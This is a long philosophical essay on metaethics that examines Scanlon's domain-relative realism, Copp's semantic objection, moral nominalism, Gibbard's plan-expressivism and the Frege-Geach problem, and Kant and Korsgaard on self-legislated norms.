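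### Scanlon's domains

In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), Scanlon uses "exist" in a single sense but holds that different kinds of thing must meet different conditions to exist. He divides what we talk about into domains, such as mathematics, natural science, and moral and practical reasoning. A domain is a subject matter, not a language in Carnap's sense, and its own standards settle what exists in it. In mathematics, for example, two is even and its only factors are one and itself, so there is an even prime number, and therefore there are numbers. Scanlon doesn't think there is a further question about whether numbers *really* exist.

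This applies only to what he calls pure claims. "Ana ought to help Ben" is a mixed claim because it is partly about what Ana said last week. The pure normative claim behind it has the form "for anyone in circumstances C, there is a reason to do A", and normative reasoning settles whether it is true.

Scanlon can use this to answer Gilbert Harman, who argued that we should believe in something only if it helps to explain natural events. Scanlon regards that as a good test for bosons, because we posit them to explain such events. We appeal to reasons to explain what people ought to do, so it is no objection that reasons don't explain natural events.

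In *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?*, Enoch and McPherson (2016) object that Scanlon hasn't said what makes something a domain. They ask whether there is a domain of apples and another of oranges. If we can make domains up as we like, it isn't clear why a domain's standards should be the final authority on anything. In his reply, *Normative realism and ontology*, Scanlon (2017) readily accepts a domain of apples, but regards it as an uninteresting part of the domain of the natural world. He also allows a domain of everything, which collects whatever exists by the standards of the other domains and adds no test of its own.

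This doesn't tell us why apples belong to the natural world and reasons don't. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh suggests, on Scanlon's behalf, that separate domains go with separate ways of existing. Perhaps apples and oranges belong to the same domain because existing, for both, is having causes and effects. For numbers and reasons, existing is something else. Aristotle and Aquinas probably believed in different ways of existing, but most philosophers since Quine have rejected the idea. Anyone who adopts it here also has to say what it is for a reason to exist. If the answer is only that the normative domain's standards count something as a reason, the account is circular, because it uses the domain to pick out the way of existing that was supposed to pick out the domain.

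### Witches and counter-reasons

Scanlon says that a well-defined and coherent way of talking commits its users to the things they talk about, provided it doesn't conflict with another domain. This proviso excludes witches. People who believed in witches thought that witches caused illness, a claim about the natural world that science gives us decisive reason to reject. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh explains that science should take precedence in such a conflict because we should assess claims about what causes what by the best methods we have for finding out about causes.

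A believer in witches could claim that witches cause nothing. This wouldn't conflict with science, so Scanlon seems to have to accept that such witches exist. I don't think he needs to worry much, because without the spells and illnesses we have no way to tell who is a witch. The believer could stipulate that a witch is any redhead born on a Friday, but then nobody would have reason to mind that there are many witches.

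Counter-reasons are more troublesome, because people use them to decide what to do. A community might speak of counter-reasons where we speak of reasons, and regard whatever we call a reason for an act as a counter-reason against it. Ana's promise, which we think counts in favour of helping Ben, would counter-count against helping him by their standards. Those standards are as clear and consistent as ours, which raises the question of why Ana should follow ours instead.

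Scanlon replies that if these people take counter-reasons to count for and against acts, they are talking about the same subject as we are, and they are wrong about it, because having made a promise just isn't a consideration against keeping it. Enoch had already found this kind of answer too easy, because the other community can give a parallel one. We can criticise them for ignoring their reasons, but "we may be counter-criticizable" for ignoring our counter-reasons. Enoch and McPherson think a traditional non-naturalist can do better by saying that people who talk about reasons are tracking the normative structure of reality and the others are not. McPherson had made a similar demand in *Against Quietist Normative Realism*, asking what distinguishes the correct normative system from other standards that merely have the form of norms.

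Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh answers with a dilemma. If claims about counter-reasons conflict with claims about reasons, they belong to the normative domain, and normative reasoning shows that they are false. If they don't conflict, they must be about something else, and somebody has to explain what it is for a counter-reason to exist without describing it as a reason. I find the first half convincing, but the second is incomplete. Two practices could guide people in opposite directions even if their users never contradicted one another, so Ana would still have to choose between helping Ben and going to the concert.

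But the traditional non-naturalist may not have closed that gap. Suppose reality has a normative structure and our word "reason" matches it. Ana can still ask why she should do what matches that structure. If the traditional non-naturalist answers that she has most reason to, that is the same kind of answer Scanlon gives.

### Copp's semantic challenge

David Copp's objection to relaxed realism concerns why moral words mean what they do. According to *Avoiding Moral Commitment*, a traditional realist would say that "right" has its meaning because it represents rightness, in roughly the way that "red" represents redness. Copp points out that relaxed realists can't say this, because on their view moral properties explain nothing, including the meanings of moral words. They also put moral truths before moral properties. Since a sentence has to mean something before it can be true, its meaning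 can't then come from those properties.

A minimalist can still say that "right" represents rightness, but for a minimalist this is little more than a remark about grammar. It cannot explain how the word got its meaning.

The obvious alternative is to explain the word's meaning by how people use it. Tiefensee describes two ways to do this. One starts with the practical states of mind that moral sentences express, and the other with the role those sentences play when people give and ask for reasons. For example, someone who accepts that Ana ought to go should be able to give a reason when asked why, and can't consistently encourage her to stay away. Tiefensee counts both approaches as expressivism because neither explains meaning by representation, and she concludes that relaxed realists have to be expressivists of some sort.

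This use of "expressivism" is broader than usual, since an account based on giving and asking for reasons does not have to say that Ana's friend expresses a feeling or a plan. The result still matters for the function claim. Relaxed realists cannot explain meaning just by pointing to a moral property. They have to say what people do with words like "ought", and on that question they may agree with philosophers who have never called themselves realists.

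### Dropping moral properties

If moral properties don't explain anything, there seems to be little reason to keep them. *Avoiding Moral Commitment* proposes that relaxed realists should be nominalists about morality, accepting that there are moral truths but denying that there are moral properties. They can't do this just by calling the properties lightweight. If "two is prime" commits us to numbers, it still does when we add that numbers exist in a special sense. Nominalists have to show that moral truths don't commit us to moral properties at all.

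Suppose that Ana goes, and consider "Ana's act is right". Quine's test for ontological commitment is to translate a claim into first-order logic and see what its variables have to range over for it to be true. The translation is roughly:

∃*x* (*x* is Ana's act and *x* is right)

For "that act was right" to be true, there must be an act, but there need not be a further thing, rightness, just as "elephants are grey" requires elephants but not greyness. The same test applies to the argument from "that she promised is a reason for Ana to help Ben" to "there are reasons". The conclusion requires only something that is a reason, in this case the fact that she promised. An error theorist accepts that fact too, so the dispute is about whether "is a reason" is true of it.

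Philosophers also say things like "rightness depends on goodness", which do seem to be about properties. The nominalist paraphrases this as "things are right because other things are good", much as we can describe the shape of a cheese instead of saying that there are three holes in it.

A harder sentence to paraphrase, adapted from Nolan, is "Ana's loyalty deserves a reward". The nominalist can say that, other things being equal, Ana deserves a reward because she is loyal. The qualification is needed because her loyalty might deserve a reward even if she doesn't, for instance because she dropped Ben's television down the stairs. The paraphrase only has to serve the speaker's purpose on that occasion, so the nominalist doesn't need a formula that fits every case.

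The nominalist thinks this is worth the trouble because we should believe in properties only if they help to explain something, and relaxed realists already say that moral properties don't. Thomasson would disagree, since she thinks properties we reach by easy arguments don't have to explain anything. Parfit also holds that talk of properties adds nothing to what we have already said. If so, it is hard to see how someone could accept that Ana's act is right but deny that it has the property of being right. Presumably the nominalist means that rightness doesn't exist in the way that stars and buildings do. Parfit agrees with that, so the two may differ only over whether to use the word "exists" for rightness at all.

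The truthmaker test seems to pose a greater threat to the view that moral truths make no claim on ontology. On this test, a claim commits us to whatever has to exist to make it true. Ana's act was right, but it would not have been if she had left a sick child alone to go. So the act's existence does not guarantee that it was right. We seem to also need the fact that the act was right, and that fact has rightness as a constituent.

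The nominalist replies that a truthmaker doesn't have to guarantee the truth it makes. Parsons's example is a beacon that alternates between red and green. The beacon itself makes "the beacon is red" true while it is red, and the same beacon makes "the beacon is green" true while it is green. On this view, what is true depends on what exists and what it is like. But a traditional realist will say that being right is part of what Ana's act is like. To resist this, the nominalist needs to hold that an act can be a certain way without there being a property that it has, which is a view about properties in general rather than about ethics.

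That deals with Ana's act, but not with a basic principle such as "promises give people reasons". *Avoiding Moral Commitment* suggests that everything makes such a principle true. If the principle is necessary, any existing thing, such as Ben's sofa, guarantees it in the trivial sense that the thing could not exist without the principle being true. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh says that nothing makes such principles true. The two suggestions are closer than they sound, because nobody would think that the sofa *explains* why promises matter. On either view, the principle does not require a moral property.

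### Taking a side on ontology

Ana's friend needs no opinion about truthmakers to say that she ought to go. In that respect, relaxed realists are right that making a moral claim doesn't require taking a position on ontology. But a philosopher who argues for this does take one. Parfit needs some truths to hold without anything in the world making them true, and Scanlon needs the conditions for existence to vary from one subject to another. The nominalist denies that there are moral properties. These are claims about existence and its relation to truth, and someone could reason flawlessly about promises without finding a reason to accept them. Dworkin and Kramer try to rely on moral arguments alone, but the comparison with astrology suggests that they too need to explain why morality is safe from outside criticism.

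Their position does change the argument with Mackie. He held that nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive. A relaxed realist who has given up moral properties can agree, but rejects his assumption that moral truth would need something objectively prescriptive. Mackie could reply that the property was never the strangest part, because it would be strange enough for it to be *true* that Ana must go whatever she wants, even if no property made it true. *Avoiding Moral Commitment* accepts that the difficulty may only have moved from what exists to how moral truth is related to reality, and tentatively favors the view that some truths do not need an explanation.

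An error theorist will ask why "promises give people reasons" should be one of those truths, when "nothing gives anyone a reason" could equally be one. The relaxed realist can only answer by giving the moral case for keeping promises. They then disagree about whether a moral argument can establish a truth that binds Ana whatever she wants, and they could still disagree about this even if they agreed on what exists.

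## What does it mean to say that norms express plans?

Relaxed realists need an account of what people do with the word "ought", and Allan Gibbard has worked out a detailed one. When Ana's friend says that Ana ought to help Ben, Gibbard thinks the friend expresses something like a plan for what to do in Ana's position. Strictly speaking, people, rather than norms, express plans, and they do so by making normative claims. A norm such as "keep your promises" is part of what they plan.

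### From accepting norms to making plans

Gibbard first presented the view as norm-expressivism in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He began with the word "rational", which he applied to whatever it makes sense to do, think or feel. He explained the word by describing the state of mind of someone who calls an act rational, rather than by saying what rational acts have in common. On his account, that person accepts norms that permit the act.

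Gibbard's book opens with the anthropologist Lorna Marshall's description of people talking night and day in a !Kung village. *Expressivism and Objectivity* (Railton 2022) explains that Gibbard thought much of this talk would have to be normative. The villagers need to divide the meat from a hunt and decide what to do about a neighbour who has become violent, and these questions remain after everyone agrees on the facts. People who can reach shared norms by talking, and who tend to act on them, will find it easier to live together.

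For moral claims, the norms govern feelings. If the friend says it would be wrong of Ana to take the ticket, the friend accepts norms that prescribe guilt for Ana and resentment for others. (Gibbard now prefers a proposal by Howard Nye, on which moral questions are about what to feel obligated to do.)

Gibbard's account of norms would be circular if accepting a norm were just believing that one ought to follow it, as a critic might suspect. *Thinking How to Live* (2003) starts instead from the more familiar idea of deciding what to do. Gibbard introduces the phrase "the thing to do" and stipulates that to conclude that an act is the thing to do is to decide on it. Daskal points out in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* (2009) that this much is only a stipulation. Gibbard's hypothesis is that our ordinary word "ought" works the same way, and critics can dispute that.

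### What planning adds to wanting

Carnap thought that value statements express wishes. Yalcin (2022) gives a reason to doubt this in *Modeling with Hyperplans*, which is that Sherlock Holmes can think he ought to pack and still prefer not to.

Gibbard's talk of plans owes a good deal to Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intentions are parts of plans and that planning is not a mixture of belief and desire. Ana can rationally want both to help Ben and to hear the concert, but she can't sensibly plan to do both. If she plans to help, she has to work out how, perhaps by borrowing a van, and she won't reopen the question every time she thinks of the band. Bratman thinks we need plans partly because we can't keep weighing our options as the facts change. He also describes policies, which are intentions for a whole type of occasion, such as always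 wearing a seat belt. The norm "Keep your promises unless something serious prevents you" looks a lot like a policy.

People with the same intention can also have different plans. Suppose Ana intends to help Ben on Saturday because she promised, and Carla intends to help him because she hopes to borrow his car. If Ben sold the car, Carla would stay at home but Ana would still help, so they have different plans for that case, even though it may never arise. Their plans for such cases show what each of them treats as a reason.

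Gibbard uses this idea to explain moral intuitions. Gibbard (2007) opens his Tanner Lectures with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's claim that people mostly jump to moral conclusions instead of reasoning their way to them. A realist might hope that some of these intuitions detect moral facts. According to Lenman's review of *Reconciling Our Aims*, the book of those lectures, Gibbard thinks that having the intuition that suffering matters means giving it weight in one's planning and being confident that one would still do so in ideal conditions for planning. Psychologists can't settle which conditions are ideal, because that is itself a question about how to plan.

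Gibbard's plans differ somewhat from everyday plans. Yalcin imagines walking to a couch and deciding to step off with the left foot. He has planned to do so but doesn't think he ought to, because the right foot would have done just as well. In *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard answers that choosing differs from picking, and that Yalcin permits himself either foot and then picks one. Gibbard also says that he mostly dropped the word "plan" in later work because it needed so many disclaimers. He now prefers to say that someone who thinks they ought to do something *requires* it of themselves. He uses "ought" here in a strong sense equivalent to "must". Ordinary "ought" is often weaker, and *Weak and strong necessity modals* (Silk 2022) examines the difference.

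The worry about circularity returns, because requiring something of oneself could just be believing that one must do it. Gibbard replies that we can identify this state by its role in leading someone to act. We can say, without using the word "ought", that once Ana has resolved her uncertainties, she permits herself some of her options, forbids herself the rest, and then does one of the things she permits.

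If norms express plans, it is puzzling how Ana could think that she ought to help Ben now and still go to the concert. In 2003, Gibbard said that she would be of more than one mind, and that some part of her would not accept the plan. Scanlon objected that someone could be convinced that he must call his doctor for a test result but be too afraid to call. Gibbard suspects that this man is really thinking "I must call, but not quite yet". Gibbard says he has recently retreated to the weaker view that believing one must act now and not doing so is possible but inconsistent, though he isn't sure he needs to retreat.

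The weaker view is easier to believe, since people seem able to break a promise while thinking they must keep it. It also preserves the claim Gibbard most needs, that Ana's conclusion bears directly on what to do. If she goes to the concert, she has failed by her own standards, not only by her friend's.

### Planning to be Ana

The friend did not promise Ben anything and will not be at his house on Saturday. Gibbard treats the friend's remark as a contingency plan. We can plan what to do if it rains, and we can also plan what to do if we are in someone else's position.

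Daskal explains why the position has to include being that very person. Suppose the friend says Ana ought to go and Carla says Ana ought to take the ticket. If the friend is only planning what the friend would do after making such a promise, and Carla is only planning what Carla would do, each can accept the other's plan too. To disagree, they have to plan for the same situation, that of being Ana, with her history, character and tastes.

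Gibbard explains the difference between taste and morality through plans for the case of being someone else. He can't stand asparagus and his wife loves it, so he plans to avoid it for the case of being himself and to enjoy it for the case of being her. Someone who thinks asparagus is a matter of taste plans this way. But Gibbard plans to abhor torture even for the case of being someone who delights in it.

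In *Deciding for Others*, Ayars keeps the link between "should" and deciding but drops the change of identity. On her view, to judge that Mary should do something is to decide that Mary do it. This seems closer to how we give advice, since Ana's friend is trying to get Ana to go, not preparing to be her. Gibbard's version has the advantage that Ana and her friend are both answering the question of what to do as Ana on Saturday.

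### The Frege-Geach problem

The best-known objection to expressivism comes from Peter Geach, who credited the underlying point to Gottlob Frege. Consider this argument:

1. Ana promised.
2. If Ana promised, she ought to go.
3. So Ana ought to go.

The argument is obviously valid. An expressivist says that someone who asserts the conclusion expresses a plan to go if in Ana's position. But someone who asserts the second premise need not have that plan. They may doubt that Ana promised, and think that if she didn't, she is free to go to the concert. So "she ought to go" doesn't seem to express a plan when it comes after "if". If it means one thing in the premise and another in the conclusion, then the argument fails in the same way as "Ben is at the bank, and banks lend money, so Ben is somewhere that lends money" does when Ben is sitting by a river.

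Gibbard's solution uses complete plans, which he calls hyperplans. A complete plan "covers any occasion for choice one might conceivably be in" and permits or forbids each option. Nobody has a plan like that, but we can represent an ordinary, incomplete plan by the set of complete plans it leaves open, just as we represent someone's incomplete knowledge by the set of possible worlds it leaves open. Normative thinking depends on both facts and plans, so Gibbard represents a state of mind by a set of pairs, each consisting of a world and a complete plan.

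A small example is enough to show how this works. Suppose there are only two worlds, one where Ana promised and one where she did not. Suppose also that in each world the only options are to go and to stay away, and that every plan chooses exactly one of them. Then there are four complete plans, and 2 × 4 = 8 pairs:

| Complete plan | World where Ana promised | World where she did not |
|---|---|---|
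| Go only if promised | go | stay |
| Always go | go | go |
| Never go | stay ✗ | stay |
| Go only if not promised | stay ✗ | go |

Accepting "if Ana promised, she ought to go" means ruling out every pair in which she promised and the plan is to stay. There are two of these, marked ✗, so six pairs remain. Accepting "Ana promised" means ruling out the whole right-hand column, where she didn't promise. That leaves two pairs, "go only if promised" and "always go", and in both the plan is to go. So anyone who accepts both premises has already ruled out every pair in which Ana may stay away, and can't reject the conclusion that she ought to go without giving up a premise.

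"She ought to go" makes the same contribution in both places, dividing the pairs into those whose plan requires going in that world and those whose plan does not. The friend can accept the conditional without planning to go, because some of the six remaining pairs include a plan to stay. The same method works for "not", "or" and the other logical words.

The account also applies to words that don't look normative. Landrum considers whether the racehorse Secretariat was an athlete. Two people may agree on every fact about the horse and still have different plans for what to treat as an athlete. On this account, they can mean the same thing by "athlete" and agree that Michael Jordan is one, yet disagree about Secretariat.

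The simple model makes the conditional too easy to accept. Carla may be certain that Ana never promised, and plan never to go in any case. Her state of mind then contains only the pair at the right of the third row. That pair is among the six, so she counts as accepting that if Ana promised, she ought to go. But treating "if Ana promised, Ben is French" this way gives equally strange results, so the problem is about "if" and not about norms. In other work Gibbard gives a different account of such conditionals.

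Yalcin raises a problem that does concern "ought". Holmes thinks he might still catch his train, so he thinks he ought to pack. He also thinks that if it is too late, he need not pack. Then he learns that it is too late. If he thought at first that he ought to pack, packing was required in every pair he left open. Learning something only removes pairs, so packing should still be required in all that remain. But Holmes sensibly concludes that he need not pack.

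Yalcin suggests that a complete plan should respond to everything Holmes knows and doesn't know, instead of to one world at a time. Gibbard accepts this for Holmes's own judgment about packing, though he thinks we still need pairs to represent what Watson thinks Holmes ought to do. He adds that we must specify when each "ought" applies, since what Holmes ought to do depends on what he knows at the time. Yalcin's amendment changes how the account represents plans but leaves its basic idea intact.

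### Schroeder on negation

In *Being For* (2008), Mark Schroeder presses a more basic difficulty. Kurth (2014), in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, cites it as a reason to doubt that expressivists have solved the Frege-Geach problem. Compare four descriptions of the friend:

- The friend thinks that Ana ought to go.
- The friend does not think that Ana ought to go.
- The friend thinks that Ana ought *not* to go.
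- The friend thinks that it is not the case that Ana ought to go.

If thinking that Ana ought to go is a plan to go, then not thinking so is the lack of that plan, and thinking that she ought not to go is a plan to stay away. This leaves no state of planning to match the thought that she doesn't have to go. A friend who thinks that Ana may do as she likes has no plan to go and no plan to stay away, but the same is true of someone who has never thought about it.

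Complete plans can represent the difference if we allow ties. Each plan can now require going, require staying, or permit either in each of the two worlds, which gives nine plans and eighteen world-plan pairs. "Ana ought to go" keeps six of these pairs, and so does "Ana ought not to go", but "it is not the case that Ana ought to go" keeps twelve.

Schroeder objects that this assumes what expressivists need to explain. Planning to go clashes with planning to stay because they are the same attitude towards two things Ana can't do together. But requiring oneself to go and permitting oneself to stay are different attitudes. Expressivists have to say why these attitudes clash too, and they can't appeal to contradictory contents, because they are trying to explain what it is for normative claims to contradict one another.

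Schroeder shows that expressivists could avoid the problem with a single attitude, which he calls "being for". To think that stealing is wrong is to be for blaming people for it, and to think that it is not wrong is to be for *not* blaming them. But he argues that, to handle sentences that mix normative and ordinary words, expressivists would then have to explain ordinary belief in terms of being for as well, which is a lot to accept just to explain negation.

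Gibbard's 2022 account of permitting and forbidding suggests a simpler answer, although he does not offer it as a reply to this objection. To permit oneself an act is to keep it on the list of options from which one will pick, and to forbid it is to take it off. Ana can't do both with the same option at once. This explains fairly well why one person's attitudes would clash, but it explains less well why the friend and Carla disagree when one permits what the other forbids, since they keep separate lists.

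### Why differing plans are disagreements

Gibbard takes the idea of disagreement in attitude from Charles Stevenson. Two football fans may want different teams to win without either thinking the other is wrong to want it. The friend and Carla, however, each think the other's attitude is wrong, and they may still think so after agreeing on every fact about Ben and the sofa.

Similarly, if Ana decides on Monday to help and on Friday not to, she usually thinks one decision was a mistake. She treats them as two answers to one question. Gibbard thinks we treat other people's conclusions the same way when we think together about how to live. A realist will say that there can't be two answers to one question unless something makes one of them correct. But Ana did not obviously rely on that when she changed her mind, since she only needed to reject her earlier decision.

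If norms are a matter of planning, however, it is surprising that people agree on as much as they do. Schroeder (2022), in *Convergence in Plan*, sorts possible explanations by strength. High-octane explanations show that the meanings of words commit every rational thinker to the same answer. Low-octane explanations appeal to causes such as evolution or popular novels. For example, evolution could explain why nearly everyone thinks it wrong to torture people for fun, since our ancestors depended on cooperation and such cruelty would have been a poor strategy. But through most of history, people also agreed that they owed less to those far away, and evolution explains that belief equally well. Schroeder thinks the first belief is almost certainly true and the second almost certainly false, but a low-octane explanation doesn't make either look more reasonable.

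Schroeder wants something in between. Players of noughts and crosses converge on the same strategies because other strategies lose. He hopes to explain similarly why everyone agrees that "steal" does not mean "give a gift", since anyone who used it that way would fail to communicate. Gibbard needs some explanation of this agreement because he came to think that claims about meaning are normative too. He would like the same sort of explanation but is "stymied", because whether people have communicated seems to depend on what their words already mean.

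An explanation of this middle kind might work better for promises. People who plan to break their promises whenever it suits them will soon find that nobody trusts them, so most people have reason to plan otherwise. But this reason only covers breaches that others are likely to notice. It would not give Ana a reason to keep her promise to help Ben if she could convincingly tell him that she was ill. A realist can say that people agree she should still help him because they recognise that this is true. That is a better explanation only if the realist can also say how they recognise it, and why their ancestors failed to recognise what they owed to distant strangers.

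### The property that every planner accepts

Gibbard also argues that all planners, including expressivists, must accept that some natural property constitutes being what one ought to do. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A complete plan settles what to do in every possible situation.
2. It has to do this by features that people could recognise. "Buy low, sell high" is useless as a plan, because nobody can tell at the time whether the price is low.
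3. So a complete plan can't treat two situations differently if they are alike in every ordinary factual respect.
4. So for each complete plan there is some natural property, perhaps a hugely complicated one, that acts have exactly when the plan requires them.
5. So anyone with a complete plan would accept that some natural property constitutes being what one ought to do.
6. However we completed our own plans, we would accept this. So we are committed to it already.

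In *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, Morton identifies the principle behind the last step. On this principle, roughly, we are committed to a claim if we would accept it in every consistent state of complete opinion and complete planning that we could reach from our current state.

In the table of eight pairs, for someone who plans always to go, the property is being an act of going. For someone who plans to go only if she promised, it is being an act of either going after a promise or staying away without one. They agree that there is such a property but disagree about which it is, as two detectives can agree that somebody killed the butler while disagreeing about who did it. The detectives expect a fact to settle their disagreement, whereas for Gibbard, asking which property it is amounts to asking how to live.

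Schroeter and Schroeter report in *Is Gibbard a Realist?* that Gibbard thinks this argument bridges the gap between expressivism and realism. A non-naturalist such as Parfit will disagree, because the argument shows at most that some natural property always goes along with being what one ought to do. Parfit can accept this and add that being what one ought to do is a *further* property. To rule this out, Gibbard needs the principle that properties which necessarily go together are the same property, and Parfit would reject it.

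The argument brings Gibbard close to a naturalist like Jackson, since they can accept exactly the same list of properties. Railton sums up Gibbard's attitude as the view that the "natural world is world enough", provided we have normative ways of thinking about it. Gibbard and Jackson still disagree about how normative *concepts* work. Jackson thinks we could in principle work out from their meaning which natural property they pick out. Gibbard thinks they are for settling what to do, so someone could know all the natural facts, understand the word "ought" perfectly, and still have to decide what to do.

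### Daskal's innocent mistakes

Daskal thinks that Gibbard's view leaves out some normative judgments. His examples are cases where we partly endorse what someone does. The most familiar kind involves ignorance. If Ben gives Ana his old address by mistake and she goes there, she makes an innocent mistake. Gibbard thinks that people can also make innocent mistakes in planning itself, even when they have all the facts.

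His example is Socrates in prison, choosing between drinking the hemlock and escaping. Suppose that on calm and thorough reflection Socrates would choose to drink, and that on equally good reflection his wife Xanthippe would choose to escape, even for the case of being Socrates. When she asks what to *do* if she is Socrates, she trusts her own considered judgment and concludes that the thing to do is escape. When she asks how to *plan* if she is Socrates, she thinks it makes sense for him to trust his own considered judgment, and concludes that the thing to plan is to drink. So she can say that he planned as he should have and still did the wrong thing.

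Daskal objects that any reason she has to defer to Socrates on one question is an equally good reason to defer on the other. It also makes little sense to plan one thing and do another while still accepting the plan. Kurth replies that she can answer the first question directly, if she is confident, then set that answer aside and ask what to do if she came to doubt her own judgment. Her two answers can then differ without conflict. This is coherent, but it gives her a plan for a case in which she has doubts. It is unclear why that plan should also be a verdict on how Socrates ought to plan, since he has no doubts.

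Daskal's other case is more extreme. Mortis is a psychopath who would still prefer to murder after ideal reflection, and who can't identify a more trustworthy adviser than himself. Daskal argues that if we plan for being Mortis, exactly as he is, we have to admit that murder is the thing to do, because Mortis has no access to any point of view from which he could see what is wrong with it. We still want to say that it *is* wrong, but Daskal thinks Gibbard has no plan left that could express this. We can't even plan to feel guilty if we are Mortis, since by the same reasoning guilt would make no sense to him. Our plans for being Mortis are therefore the same as those of someone who thinks his murders are fine.

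Kurth accepts that murder is the thing to do if one is Mortis, but replies that we can assess planners as well as plans. Our plans for how to plan include views about whom to trust, and we don't trust people whose judgments are monstrous. So among ourselves we can say that Mortis is mistaken, although saying it to him would be mere browbeating. Kurth notes that Gibbard accepts the limits this places on objectivity. Gibbard thinks we can't say what makes a mind the right kind for judging without settling "by fiat basic controversies over how to plan". He also thinks that discussing how to live has a point only among people whose reactions are alike enough.

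Kurth may have conceded too much. Mortis cannot see anything wrong with murder, but it does not follow that we must plan to murder if we are Mortis. A plan has to use features that the agent can recognise, and Mortis can recognise a killing as well as anyone. He could follow the plan "Don't kill people", although he sees no reason to. Gibbard plans in this way for the case of being someone who loves torture, and he can do the same for Mortis. Our plans then do reflect the judgment that Mortis acts wrongly.

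Realists will still be dissatisfied, since Mortis also has a plan for being Mortis, and Gibbard identifies nothing independent of all plans that makes our plan better than Mortis's. This objection has little to do with innocent mistakes and instead restates the independence thesis, which realists accept and expressivists try to do without.

### Pettit's challenge

Philip Pettit, responding to *Thinking How to Live*, argued that Gibbard's machinery supports cognitivism, the view that normative judgments are beliefs about how things are. In the eight-pair example, we ruled out plans the same way we ruled out worlds. A cognitivist could treat each complete plan as a *hypothesis* about what people ought to do, and ruling out a plan as believing that the hypothesis is false. The same six pairs would survive the first premise and the same two the second, and the argument about Ana would be valid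 for the same reason. Yalcin keeps hyperplans but drops the claim that normative judgments are states of planning.

So the calculation shows that expressivists can have the same logic as everyone else, which is enough to solve the Frege-Geach problem, but it does not show that expressivism is true. An argument for cognitivism would need the further premise that behaving like a belief in logic, and in agreement and disagreement, is all there is to being a belief.

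Gibbard thinks there is a further difference between factual and normative beliefs. Yalcin's version is that one of the possible worlds is actual, but there is no "actual hyperplan". Gibbard is willing to call normative claims true, so he can't rely only on denying that any plan is the correct one. He relies mainly on a difference in how we explain the two kinds of belief. We explain what it is to believe that the cat is on the mat partly by mentioning cats, mats and our dealings with them. Gibbard thinks that when we explain what it is to believe that Ana ought to go, we describe the belief's role in deciding what to do, and that adding a fact for the belief to represent would not help.

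If he is right, a realist who says that one complete plan is correct does not yet disagree with him. To disagree, the realist must also claim that the plan's correctness helps to explain what people are thinking when they use the word "ought". Traditional non-naturalists may be willing to say this, but relaxed realists are not, because they hold that moral properties explain nothing.

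## What does it mean to say that norms are laws agents make?

Gibbard's theory explains what Ana is doing when she decides she ought to help Ben, but it allows her to plan otherwise without inconsistency. Immanuel Kant thought rational agents have less freedom than this. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that the same moral laws bind all of them, even though each agent gives these laws to herself.

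### Kant's lawgiver

Kant took the model from politics. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had argued that people can be free and still be subject to laws if they make the laws together. Kant says that a rational being likewise "obeys no law except what he at the same time enacts himself". Reath (1994), in *Legislating the Moral Law*, explains why this is hard to take literally. Legislators ordinarily decide what the law will be, and it isn't law until they enact it. But Ana can't decide what morality requires of her or escape its requirements by voting against them.

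Kant's argument starts from freedom. Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, sets it out in roughly these steps:

1. When Ana decides what to do, she can't regard her choice as determined by anything outside her will.
2. But her will is a kind of cause, so it must work by some law or principle.
3. This law can't come from outside either, so it must be the will's own.
4. A will that no other law binds is bound only by principles whose universal form makes them laws.
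5. So the will's own law is the categorical imperative, which tells us to act only on principles that we can will as universal laws.

The fourth step is the hardest to follow. If Ana had to keep her promises only because God commands it, the law to keep them would bind only those who must obey God. A law that binds every rational agent can't depend on a further law in this way, so Kant thinks its form must be enough to make it a law.

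Kant applies this test to maxims, which state both what someone will do and why. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, illustrates the idea with Plato's example of a borrowed weapon, and Ana's case works the same way. She may break her promise because her father is in hospital. If she had promised nothing, she could also keep Saturday free to hear the band. But she must not break her promise just to hear the band. The fault lies in combining that act with that purpose, since each can be acceptable without the other. Ana can't will that everyone break promises whenever something more enjoyable comes up, because nobody would then rely on promises, including hers.

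Korsgaard accepts that a free agent needs a law but thinks that this does not commit the agent to morality, because it leaves open whom the law must cover. Someone who treats every passing desire as a reason has a law of a sort, and so does an egoist, whose law covers the whole of her own life and nobody else's. Only a law that all rational beings could agree to act on together would be the moral law.

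### What the word "ought" is for

Korsgaard also asks why people have words like "ought", and her answer is central to her disagreement with realism.

Korsgaard accepts normative truth in the form of what she calls procedural realism, the view that there are right and wrong ways to answer normative questions. She argues against substantive realism, the view that our procedures for answering those questions are right because they track independent facts. Suppose that morality requires something much harder of Ana than carrying a sofa, such as dying rather than betraying Ben, and she asks whether she really must. The substantive realist can reply that it is a fact that she must. But Korsgaard thinks people believe in such facts only because they are already confident that they have obligations, and Ana has just lost that confidence.

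Korsgaard mockingly describes substantive realists as holding that people acquired words like "ought" after noticing normative entities "wafting by", and that we now apply our knowledge of these entities much as engineers apply physics. She traces this picture to the assumption that every concept's function is to describe reality. She finds the same assumption in sceptics who say that there are no moral reasons because we can explain people's moral beliefs without them. The same argument would rule out reasons for belief, since we can explain why people believe they are mortal without supposing that such reasons exist. We would then have no reason to believe the sceptic's argument.

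Her own account starts from people's ability to step back from their inclinations and ask whether to act on them. This gives them a problem, and "right" names whatever solves it. She takes the model from John Rawls, who distinguished the *concept* of justice from *conceptions* of justice. The concept refers to the problem of how to distribute the benefits of social cooperation, and a conception is a principle proposed as its solution.

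"What Ana ought to do on Saturday" is then a bit like "the answer to 7 down". We can use the second phrase before we know the answer, and nobody had to observe a property of being the answer for us to have the phrase. This is what Korsgaard means when she says that a normative concept refers *schematically* to the solution of a practical problem. To give an account of the concept, a philosopher has to work out the solution.

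Korsgaard's simplest example of a solution is taking the means to one's ends. If Ana intends to be at Ben's by nine, and only the 8.15 bus will get her there, she has a reason to catch it. Few people think we must add a normative entity to the world to explain this. Kant's explanation is that anyone who intends something, rather than merely wishing for it, has already set themselves to take the means. Korsgaard hopes to explain moral reasons similarly, by what willing anything at all involves.

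The function claim is clearest here. Korsgaard and a substantive realist could accept all the same normative truths and still disagree about why we have the concepts we use to state them. She later called realism, in the sense she accepts, true but "boring", a remark Hussain and Shah examine in *Metaethics and Its Discontents*.

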